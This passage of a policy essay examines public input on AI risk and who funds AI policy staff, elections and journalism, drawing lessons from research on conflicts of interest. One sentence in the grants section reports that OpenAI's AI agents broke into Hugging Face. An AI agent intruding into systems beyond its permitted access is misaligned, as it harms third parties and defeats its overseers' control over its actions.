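Australia did better. In 2023 it took comments for two months, held a virtual town hall and roundtables, and received 510 submissions. Five months later it published a reply that linked people's concerns to specific measures, including a temporary group of experts to advise on guardrails. Aaronson and Moreno still conclude that none of the three governments was responsive, which seems harsh on Australia given their own account of the expert group. A government that takes comments seriously can still reject most of them, but it has to explain why.

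Comments written by AI in bulk are a newer problem. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, had a language model write 1,001 comments on an Idaho proposal to change Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. They made up more than half of the comments on the federal website, and people Weiss asked to identify them did no better than guessing. Weiss then withdrew them. Today's models write far better, and anyone can use them to send thousands of letters in different styles.

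Officials can limit the damage from mass comment campaigns by not treating the number of comments as a vote. If 10,000 letters make the same argument, it needs one good answer, whether people or AI wrote them. Checking every sender's identity would also help, but it would discourage people who need anonymity, such as employees who want to warn about their company's models. Officials may use AI to group the arguments, as IFP did, but a model could overlook an unusual objection or merge it with a common one. To catch such mistakes, they can publish the groupings and let senders report errors before the final decision.

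### What opinion polls measure

A poll of a representative sample avoids the problem of self-selected participants, but the result depends heavily on the question asked. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) brings together evidence from three kinds of question.

Around 60% of people say they worry about losing control of AI when pollsters ask them directly. Similar shares worry about AI's effect on relationships (60%) and jobs (57%), according to a June 2025 survey of roughly 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. An official who saw only these figures might conclude that the public ranks catastrophe equally with more immediate harms.

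In the same survey, however, people considered AI less important than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. People can worry about a problem when asked about it and still want the government to deal with others first.

The third kind of question is what would move people to act. In October 2025 the researchers tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 American adults to find out which would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Each message therefore appeared about 3,500 times, enough to rank them fairly reliably.

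Messages about jobs ranked first, and messages about children also did well. Messages about existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Americans may still be concerned about extinction despite this result. The method produces only relative scores, so one theme must finish last even if people find all six alarming. The wording also affected the results. One odd message about an AI therapist lowered the mental health theme's overall score. Weapons of mass destruction are also a catastrophic risk and scored better than existential risk, so the test is weaker evidence about catastrophic risk in general.

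Small changes to a question can greatly change people's answers. As described earlier, people put the chance of extinction about a million times lower when they answered in odds than in percentages. An official who wants to cite public concern should therefore publish the exact question, and ideally a second version that might give the opposite impression. For example, "Are you worried that people will lose control of AI?" could appear beside "Which of these ten problems should the government deal with first?"

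Trippenbach and colleagues openly aim to persuade people. They propose to mobilise the public around jobs and children, and to use the resulting demand for regulation to reduce AI risks more generally. Campaigners may choose whichever true argument works best. But if a government adopted a law mainly to prevent extinction and defended it in public as a way to protect jobs, it would be hiding the premise that citizens most need to examine, which is that AI could cause extinction.

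### Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls

Most people who answer a poll have spent a few seconds on the question. A citizens' assembly gives a small group time to learn about an issue before making recommendations. The organisers choose members at random, adjust the selection so that the group resembles the population, and let the members question experts.

Snohomish County, in Washington State, held a civic assembly on AI in May and June 2026. According to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, 29 residents met for about 40 hours over three weekends. The organisers chose them at random, taking account of age, gender, background and place of residence. Barrett and Greene report that participants were offered $500, or about $12.50 an hour, which could help with child care or travel. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy*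 (2026) reports that many arrived with strong views. They heard from specialists, discussed the values they shared and compared possible policies. According to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County is Showing us What Civics Looks Like*, they agreed on a set of recommendations for the county council.

The residents' task was to advise on how the county itself should use AI. The assembly shows that ordinary people will put serious effort into AI policy, but not how they would judge catastrophic risk, because local services are easier to picture than the loss of human control over a future system. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* reported 40 residents at the start. If 11 dropped out, the organisers should publish who left, because the remaining 29 may no longer resemble the county. Even a random group of that size could differ from the whole population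 by about 18 percentage points on an evenly divided question. Officials should value an assembly for its reasons and recommendations, and not report its votes as public opinion.

A deliberative poll tries to measure what a representative group of people think about a subject once they have learned about it and discussed it. Researchers poll a large random sample, give its members balanced briefing papers, let them discuss the subject in small groups and question experts, and then poll them again. The difference between the two polls shows how information and discussion changed people's views. In 2023 Stanford University and Meta used this method with about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to ask how AI chatbots should behave. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points for the whole group.

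Companies have also tried cheaper methods. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans online to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. About half of the ideas overlapped with the rules Anthropic had written itself, and the public's version emphasized impartiality more. This suggests that a company's staff cannot assume they know what the public would choose.

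A government could run a deliberative poll on catastrophic risk, describing a specific danger, setting out the evidence for and against it, and asking people how much spending or delay they would accept to reduce it. The options should include doing nothing, and the briefing should explain what people would lose under each policy.

### What can lay people judge?

Many experts doubt that ordinary citizens can say anything useful about whether an AI model might escape human control, and the evidence partly supports them. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, experts and superforecasters predicted near-term events much better than educated members of the public. The million-fold gap between estimates given as odds and as percentages also suggests that most people have no settled view about very small probabilities. A random group of citizens is therefore a poor source of forecasts.

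In *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026), a former Meta employee who worked on the company's programme with Stanford proposes that the public set values and priorities and that experts work out how to put them into practice. Citizens would then decide the moral premises, which experts have no special claim to settle. A computer scientist may know far more than a nurse about how a model works, but that knowledge does not establish how much danger the nurse's children should bear for faster medical progress.

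Rose also argues that involving the public rebuilds trust, citing Taiwan as an example. A former digital minister there credited new forms of participation with helping to raise trust from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020. This is weak evidence for the effect of participation, because Taiwan also elected a new government and handled the start of the COVID-19 pandemic well in those years.

Values and facts are harder to separate than Rose suggests. People need some idea of a risk's size to decide whether it is acceptable, and the experts who tell them can influence that decision. Experts also make moral choices in their technical work, such as which harms to count. Lay people, in turn, sometimes know relevant facts. A care worker may see how colleagues misuse a chatbot long before its developer does, which is the Greenlining Institute's best argument for consulting the people a system affects.

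Officials can reduce the problem by asking citizens how bad it would be to miss a real danger compared with passing a needless law. Citizens can judge this without knowing how likely the danger is, and the earlier rule for deciding when to act relies on the same comparison. Suppose the typical member of a deliberative poll says that missing a particular danger would be 24 times as bad as passing a needless law. The rule then favours acting if the danger has more than a 4% chance of being real.

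| Experts' range for the danger | What follows from the citizens' answer |
|---|---|
| 10% to 40% | Pass the law. |
| 0.1% to 1% | Do not pass it yet. |
| 1% to 10% | The decision depends on which experts are right, and officials should say so. |

The calculation assumes that the law would prevent the harm, so the threshold should be higher if the law might not work. Citizens will also disagree, and a single typical answer would hide that. In Canada, for instance, BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation* found a divided public. Officials should publish the range of answers and show whether using the answers at either end would change the decision.

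Whoever writes the briefing papers has a great deal of influence over what the citizens recommend. A group will probably recommend strict rules if it hears only from people who fear catastrophe, and probably won't if it hears only from developers. Before the first meeting, the organisers should let a prominent supporter and a prominent opponent of the policy each correct the briefing. If they cannot agree on a passage, the citizens should see both versions.

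## Tracing who staffs and funds the policy work

People who write briefing papers, aides who draft bills and journalists who report on those bills are all paid by someone who may have views about AI. Citizens can learn from this funding which groups had a chance to set the agenda, but not whether an argument is sound.

Public records can establish that someone made a payment, held a post or wrote a draft, but they rarely show that any of these changed a government's priorities. Showing that requires comparing what the government did with what it would have done otherwise, so the claim remains an inference even when every payment is on record. News stories often fail to distinguish involvement from influence, whether they are about people who fear an AI catastrophe or people who dismiss the risk.

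### Where to look

| Channel | Records to check | What they usually leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Fellowship programmes' placement lists, career histories | What the person worked on |
| Research grants | Funders' grant databases, American charities' tax returns | The original donor, if the money came through an intermediary |
| Advisory posts | Board pages, registers of interests | What advice the person gave |
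| Media funding | Grant announcements, notes beside articles | Whether the editor would have run the story anyway |
| Election spending | Filings with the Federal Election Commission | Donors to nonprofits that may keep them secret |

### The Horizon fellows

The best-known American case became public in October 2023, when *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy, which also commissioned Carlsmith's report, got most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains people with technical expertise for about ten weeks, helps them find a host and pays them to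 work there for a year or two. A 1970 federal law allows such arrangements.

The fellows' funding and placements are well documented. Open Philanthropy's grant record shows $2,869,940 for the 2022 class and names all 15 fellows. Two worked in the Senate, three in federal agencies and ten at think tanks and other nonprofits. One of the ten was at the Center for Democracy & Technology, which later commented on California's draft report. Some of the fellows worked on biosecurity rather than AI.

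By 2023 the programme had fellows working for the senators who mattered most for AI legislation. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) reports that the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, relied on three colleagues for this legislation, and that each had a fellow working on AI or a related issue. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, who had unveiled plans to license AI developers, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

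Critics charged that the fellows belonged to a network that drew Congress's attention to distant dangers and away from biased or inaccurate systems already in use. Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* cites more than half a dozen sceptical researchers who thought the network was skewing how policymakers discussed AI safety. Critics also charged that the rules the network favoured would help the leading AI companies, some of which had ties to Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy replied that rules for the most advanced models would cost companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic the most. Its critics answered that limits on who may build risky systems would protect companies that were already ahead.

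A critic in the Politico story called the money supporting AI fellows and staff "overwhelmingly lopsided". Lobbying was lopsided in the other direction. Lazzaro reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying across all subjects in 2022, about 26 times what Horizon spent in its first year as an independent nonprofit.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered the charges in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said that Open Philanthropy had been "really hands-off", that Horizon took no policy positions, and that fellows and their hosts decided what to work on. Horizon's fundraising policy also ruled out donors who wanted particular policy outcomes. Asked about fellows from big AI companies, Zwetsloot said some former employees were quite critical of those companies.

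This answer deals with direct instructions, but a funder can affect an agenda without giving any. Paying for specialists in AI and biosecurity, but not in housing or welfare fraud, makes it easier for an office to work on AI and biosecurity. The programme may also attract people who already worry about catastrophe, even though Horizon says it does not screen for ideology. But some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

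Offices may also influence the fellowship, since hosts choose their fellows. Senator Martin Heinrich, who hosted a fellow from the 2022 class, had helped found the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, so his interest in AI cannot have come from the fellow. The fellow may still have changed which AI problems he worked on.

The Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, reported a more specific case. Senator Jim Banks hosted a Horizon fellow and in August 2025 introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying advanced chips. Many effective altruists favour limits on chip exports to China, but so do many national security conservatives with no connection to the movement. Any role the fellow had in the bill is undocumented, and Banks's office did not respond when the Examiner asked about it. An early draft with the fellow's name on it would be much better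 evidence of such a role than the timing is.

#### Later placements and funders

The programme has grown since the controversy. Horizon has made more than 80 placements since 2022 and plans 35 more for 2026, its largest class so far, according to one of its job advertisements. According to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), over 90% of former fellows moved into full-time policy or government jobs. Both figures come from recruitment material and may overstate the programme's success. They suggest that a one-year placement often leads to a career, so any measure of the programme's reach should include former fellows. The Examiner found nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, which makes a simple partisan explanation unlikely.

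Horizon's funders are harder to identify than its fellows. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports a total of $30.1 million in grants between 2022 and 2024, based on tax filings. The largest, $11.8 million, came from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Another $14 million came from the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which mostly pass on other people's money, so the filings don't show who decided to give nearly half of the total.

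### Fellows with industry money

Two months after the Horizon story, the same reporter's *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) described a programme partly funded by AI companies themselves. It reported that the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a science nonprofit that has placed fellows in government for 50 years, had six AI fellows in Senate offices. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the money. Two of the six fellows had worked for big technology companies.

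The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising both Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI. He proposed it to the head of AAAS over dinner in July 2023, then wrote to friends at the companies to ask for money. The fellows started that October. Mundie said nobody at the companies had suggested the plan, and an OpenAI spokesperson agreed that Mundie had not acted for the company. AAAS said the companies had no say in who became a fellow or where the fellows worked.

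Critics feared that these fellows, like Horizon's, would distract Congress from rules against biased and inaccurate systems. Bordelon's report documents the funding and Mundie's part in it, but does not identify any bill that a fellow weakened. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called both programmes a conflict of interest.

Two of the offices, Heinrich's and Mike Rounds's, had fellows from both programmes. If either senator had changed his position on AI, critics could have blamed Open Philanthropy as easily as the technology companies, and the funding records could not have shown which explanation was right.

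The funding also overlapped. Horizon gave AAAS $150,000 to help start its AI programme, so a hostile writer could describe the same AAAS fellow as "funded by Google" or as "funded by effective altruists". Both descriptions would be partly true but misleading. Investigators can avoid this by giving each funder's share and saying how many steps lie between the donor and the fellow, since almost anyone in Washington can be connected to almost anyone else in enough steps.

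Congress relies on outside money partly because it employs few technical experts. It closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and staff budgets have tightened. TechCongress, which has placed fellows since 2016, started with money from the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman but later stopped taking corporate funds. Its founder, Travis Moore, told Bordelon that technical knowledge helps fellows resist special interests. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists 15 fellows in Congress for 2026. The group has also created an AI safety fellowship in government, for which it offers $190,000 a year. Permanent public staff would reduce the reliance on outside money more than any rule about donors, but Congress would have to pay for them.

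### Moves between companies and government

Fellows are usually early or midway in their careers. Senior officials have more power, and under both recent administrations some have moved between government and AI companies.

Under President Biden, the US AI Safety Institute hired Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, to lead its work on AI safety. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, joined Anthropic after leaving government. Under President Trump, Michael Kratsios returned to the White House in 2025 to run its science and technology office. He had been the government's chief technology officer in Trump's first term and then an executive at Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers. Sriram Krishnan became a White House adviser on AI after working as a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI.

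Kratsios was also one of three officials who signed the introduction to the AI Action Plan. But it would be a guess to say that his time at Scale AI explains the plan's emphasis on speed, since Trump had already set the goal of dominance. The same caution applies to people who move from safety research into government. Christiano worried about AI catastrophe long before he joined the institute, which may have hired him because its leaders already shared that concern.

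Occasionally someone claims influence openly. Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and a forthcoming White House action on AI, according to the Examiner. Matheny once sat on Horizon's advisory board, and RAND has hosted Horizon fellows. His statement is stronger evidence of influence than a shared funder because it concerns particular policies. But leaders have reasons to tell staff that their work matters, so an investigator would want to compare RAND's papers with the text of the rules.

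#### Britain

Laurie Clarke's September 2023 Politico article, *How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans*, gave a similar account of Britain. It linked the government's new interest in extreme risks to people connected with effective altruism. The government had chosen Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had put money into Anthropic, to chair its AI taskforce. The taskforce worked with the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had funded.

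But the order of events counts against the claim that the taskforce started the change, though its members could have strengthened it. Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May 2023, before Hogarth's appointment, and their joint statement mentioned "existential threats". The companies' leaders may have influenced the prime minister more than the taskforce's advisers did. He may also have seen an opportunity for Britain to lead on a new subject.

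People have continued to move in both directions. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* says that former members of GovAI, a research group that began in Oxford, have worked for the UK AI Security Institute, the EU's AI Office, US government departments, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak became a paid adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in 2025, after leaving office, and said he would give the money to charity. A later job cannot have caused an earlier decision, though the hope of one might have, and public records almost never show what a minister hoped for.

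### Grants and the money still to come

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, so anyone tracing its grants has to search for both names. One of its largest AI safety grants is $36 million to the nonprofit Redwood Research. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood was one of two outside groups OpenAI brought in after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

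A sceptic about catastrophe might suspect Redwood of exaggerating the danger because its main funder cares about it, while a critic of OpenAI might suspect Redwood of being too gentle because the company had invited it in. The funding records cannot show whether either suspicion is right. A reader would learn more by checking whether the evidence in Redwood's findings supports its conclusions.

Much larger sums may follow. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public as planned. Donors could give the money to any cause, but if only 1% went to AI policy, that would be $400 million a year, more than eight times what safety advocates had spent on the 2026 elections by mid-October.

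Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth. Donors who hold AI shares might avoid supporting a ban or a long pause, because either could wipe out the fortune they planned to give away. Critics of the safety movement usually assume instead that its money pushes towards stricter rules. Nobody has shown that donors' AI shareholdings have changed a grant. A foundation could make this easier to check by publishing how much of its money comes from AI shares and what kinds of policy work it declines to fund.

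### Election spending

A super PAC is an American committee that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the best-known super PAC opposed to strict AI rules, began in 2025 with more than $100 million, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the aim of such groups as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them.

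Opponents of these groups also had a lot of money. In October, *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on candidates of both parties, but it didn't say who compiled the figures. After the election, *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) counted $44.4 million from super PACs on the side of regulation and $27.9 million from Leading the Future's side. The two reports cannot be compared directly because Gage's totals cover only what super PACs spent independently of candidates, while Curi's includes gifts from individuals.

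| Network | Known donors | Aim | Results in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, $25 million | One federal law in place of state AI laws | Lost the three competitive races it chose |
| Public First | Anthropic, $40 million to its nonprofit arm; Anthropic's chief executive and some of its researchers | Binding rules for the leading developers, with support from both parties | Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost |
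| Guardrails Alliance | AI workers and unions of teachers and professors | Make AI-industry money a liability for candidates | All five of its targets lost |

Anthropic's $40 million, the largest gift in the table, went to the side that wants regulation, so it would be wrong to describe this contest as the AI industry against the public. Bond and McDaniel (2026), in *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, trace the spending to disagreements within the industry. Readers can't tell from a donation whether a company fears its own technology or expects new rules to hurt its rivals more.

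Investigators also need to separate a company's money from its employees' money. The documented gift to Leading the Future came from the Brockmans, though journalists sometimes call the group OpenAI-backed. Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million because OpenAI staff objected strongly. Other OpenAI employees gave to the safety side.

Donors' explanations for their giving are worth recording, though they can't be checked. Jacob Eliosoff, an investor active in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he began giving after seeing Leading the Future's early fundraising. He feared a repeat of 2024, when, in his view, cryptocurrency companies used election money to shape most candidates' positions. Leading the Future told Curi that a bill would need 60 votes in the Senate, so anyone serious about safety should build a broad coalition.

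#### Did the money change anything?

The results seem to favour the safety side, but most of its winning candidates were Democrats in a year when their party gained more than 40 House seats. Public First supported candidates from both parties. Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost, which suggests that party mattered much more than its money. Gage also warns that the effects of money and the Democratic wave are hard to separate.

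Curi (2026) reported before the vote, in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*, that the group opposed both Democrats and Republicans. One of the five targets that lost was a Democrat, Jimmy Gomez of California. The national swing to the Democrats is a less obvious explanation for his loss than for a Republican's, but one race is too little evidence that the group's spending works.

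Winning a race may not change policy either. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's law on advanced AI, and he lost his primary. But the winner, Micah Lasher, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The spending could still have frightened other candidates into silence, as Eliosoff feared. Researchers could test that by comparing what candidates said about AI before and after the group began buying advertisements.

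The sources have leanings. Hashim and Irwin write for *Transformer*, a newsletter sympathetic to AI safety, which says its reporting may have contributed to the revolt at OpenAI. Gage runs a group with roots in progressive campaign technology and takes her spending figures from *Transformer*'s tracker. Anyone can check those figures against the official filings, so the writers' sympathies matter less for the figures than for judgements about who "won".

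### Paying for journalism

Donors also pay for reporting on AI. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reports that the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit close to the AI safety movement, has promised to spend $10 million on AI coverage by the end of 2027. Tarbell also publishes *Transformer*, the best-known tracker of AI election money, and has ties to one of the sides *Transformer* tracks.

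Other funders favour different stories. *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* announces Pulitzer Center fellowships of up to $25,000 each for nine journalists to investigate surveillance, data centres and government use of AI. In the announcement, the Center accuses large technology companies of "pushing inevitability and extinction narratives". The fellowships cost at most $225,000, far less than Tarbell's promised $10 million, though the Center may also fund other AI reporting.

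Neither grant shows that a funder dictated a story, and a reporter may have sought the money because they already cared about the subject. But grants can increase the number of stories about one kind of harm even if every story is accurate. A minister who cites heavy press coverage as evidence of public concern should therefore check how much of that coverage donors funded.

### Accusations about the warnings and the backlash

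In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned in a post that AI companies were gambling with humanity's survival. More than 100 million people read the post within a day. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) that the resignation was part of an organised media strategy by effective altruists. Goertzel has spent decades trying to build human-level AI and has long opposed predictions of doom.

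Goertzel's main evidence is that Coxon belonged to this network before joining either OpenAI or Anthropic. If so, the popular story of a programmer who suddenly became alarmed is wrong. But people with the same beliefs often promote the same message without being told to, so this wouldn't show that anyone planned the resignation. Goertzel himself thinks Coxon's fear is sincere. Evidence of coordination would include messages in which people agreed on the timing or wording in advance, or a payment for publicity.

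In the conservative Washington Examiner, Crozier (2026) made a broader charge in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, writing that allies of Anthropic were backing the organisations that issued warnings. Such backing is a good reason to question whether the organisations are independent, but it does not show that they are wrong about the danger or that they would have kept quiet without the money.

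Trump officials also attacked effective altruism. The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and a senior Pentagon official called the movement's ideology "dangerous". *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports critics' view that the attacks were meant to discredit public anxiety about AI before it led to legislation. The movement has since tried to answer accusations that include alarmism and cult-like behaviour, according to *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (eNCA, 2026). The article calls Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a key figure in the movement's early days, but he now denies any link to it. Investigators should therefore date each connection and not treat an old one as current.

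The counter-accusation came from Model Republic, a publication of the Midas Project, which campaigns for stricter oversight of AI companies. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argued that industry insiders and political groups were promoting the attacks on people who warn about AI. He conceded that many well-funded groups were spreading warnings too, and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism. Like the case against Coxon, his argument relies partly on who promoted a message, which does not show who started it.

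Two months later, Model Republic published more specific evidence. *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 influencers who had probably received money to promote articles, most of them favourable to the AI industry. Some defended sales of AI chips to China, and others attacked "AI doomers". One post was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI, a group connected to Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz. That post documents one paid message, but the other payments are inferred from patterns in the posts, most of which carried no label. Contracts or invoices from Urban Legend, the marketing company that appears to have organised the campaigns, would show how many influencers were paid and by whom.

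## Disclosing interests and balancing advice

A conflict of interest is a financial, professional or ideological stake that could bias someone's advice, whether or not it does. An invoice can prove that a company paid someone to defend chip sales, but a minister who reads it won't know how far to discount that person's argument. The best evidence on how often such conflicts matter comes from medicine, where researchers have run thousands of trials on similar questions and reported who paid for them.

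### What sponsorship does to research

Cochrane's 2017 review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, combined 75 papers comparing industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies reported favourable results 1.27 times as often as the others, so if 50 of every 100 independent trials favoured a drug, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. They reported favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. Standard checks for badly run trials did not explain the gap, and sponsored trials were better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment.

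Companies also tend to test more effective drugs and to compare them with weaker ones, as Oostrom found in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (2024). To separate the effect of sponsorship from those choices, Oostrom compared trials of the same psychiatric drugs under different funders. Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor beat its rival Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone paid for, but in only one of three others. Across all the trials, a drug looked 49% more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial. Most of that gap arose because trials in which the sponsor's drug did badly were less likely to be published. The gap was smaller among trials that researchers had registered in advance, which makes a missing result easier to notice.

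Food research shows a similar pattern. Katan (2007), in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, describes an analysis of studies of milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. None of the 16 intervention studies funded solely by industry reported an unfavourable result, compared with seven of 19 others. The pattern is less consistent in surgery, where *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* counts five studies that linked industry funding to positive results and six that found no link.

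Nobody can apply these percentages to AI policy papers, which have no standard outcome to compare, but selective publication is a problem in AI too. A developer could run ten safety tests and publish only the seven with reassuring results, and a nonprofit that warns about AI could run ten experiments and publish only the one with an alarming result. A government could ask both to register important tests before running them and to report every result.

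### How tobacco money worked

In 1954 American tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with people who protect public health. They also set up a council to fund independent research. By 1986 the council was boasting of more than $130 million in support and nearly 2,600 scientific papers.

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) describes how the council spent this money. Lawyers usually chose the projects, and they turned down proposals that accepted that smoking is dangerous. Most of the money funded research unrelated to tobacco's effects on health, such as the basic science of cancer. Some funded studies of other possible causes of lung cancer, including keeping pet birds. Much of this research was good, but it left out the most important question, which was how tobacco affects health. The public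 learned the motive only in 1998, through lawsuits.

The tobacco case shows several ways money can change advice without anyone writing anything false. The simplest is to choose advisers who already agree with the funder. Tobacco companies looked for European scientists with no previous industry ties who might testify against limits on second-hand smoke. Advisers chosen this way can be completely sincere. The same method would work easily in AI policy, where experts disagree so much that any funder, whether a foundation worried about extinction or a company worried about regulation, can find a capable person who shares its view.

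Funders can influence policy research, as they can journalism, by choosing which questions are studied. A minister who reads a lot of funded research could then mistake the funders' interests for the relative size of the problems.

Fear of offending a funder is harder to prove. Imperial Tobacco stopped supporting a law conference at the University of Toronto after students there helped bring charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor. For AI, the Abdallas point to the Vector Institute, a Toronto research centre that gets about a third of its money from industry and has largely kept quiet about ethical problems at the companies that fund it, though they concede that its funding may not be the reason.

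Control of drafting is the easiest to check, because the contract determines whether the funder can edit or block a paper. The Abdallas cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" on some subjects. Those scientists were Google employees, so the documents don't show that the company edits the work of professors it funds.

#### How far the comparison with technology companies goes

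The Abdallas also looked up the funding of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Of 49 who had published on AI ethics, they could trace the funding of 33. Large technology companies had directly funded 19 of these (58%), and 32 had at some point taken their money or worked for them. The 19 make up 39% of all 49 professors, including the 16 whose funding is unknown.

The share was also 58% among all the AI professors with known funding, so these figures don't suggest that companies were targeting ethicists. Unlike the drug studies, the Abdallas' paper didn't compare what funded and unfunded professors wrote. It shows that companies had many opportunities for influence, but doesn't measure how much influence they had. Mohamed Abdalla discloses an internship at Google and some funding from the Vector Institute. He would therefore count as having ties to the industry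 by the paper's own broad measure, yet he co-wrote a sharp attack on the industry.

The Abdallas admit that the tobacco analogy is imperfect and that they chose it partly to provoke a gut reaction. Doctors can count deaths from smoking, but AI's harms are harder to trace, and AI also has large benefits. The tobacco story is a useful guide to what to look for, but it is not evidence that AI companies are doing the same things.

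### Can a funded argument still be sound?

An adviser's interests matter more when readers have to take something on trust, such as a probability based on judgement, a summary of a confidential test or a selection of studies to cite. But if a developer's lawyer says that a bill defines "safety incident" so loosely that it would cover spelling mistakes, anyone can read the bill and check, so the lawyer's salary makes no difference.

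Readers should therefore use a disclosed interest to decide which premise to check first, not as a substitute for checking. For an adviser paid by an AI company, that premise might be the claim that new safety duties would make the United States lose its lead over China. For a nonprofit whose donors fear extinction, it might be the forecast of extinction risk. If the premise has good independent support, the interest is no reason to reject it.

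Readers of a policy paper need to check its argument and evidence, but they also need to look for evidence it leaves out. An author's interests suggest what might be missing. Someone who had checked each published drug trial separately would have missed the main problem, which was the trials that nobody published.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure can also change how the adviser behaves. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* by asking students to estimate the value of coins in jars. Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the full design. The 147 students were either estimators, who saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, or advisers, who could examine it closely and suggest a value. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate, while others earned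 more when it was too high. The experimenters told only some of the estimators about this conflict of interest.

| | Shared interest | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers' average suggestion (true average $18.16) | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimators' average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimators' average error, ignoring direction | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

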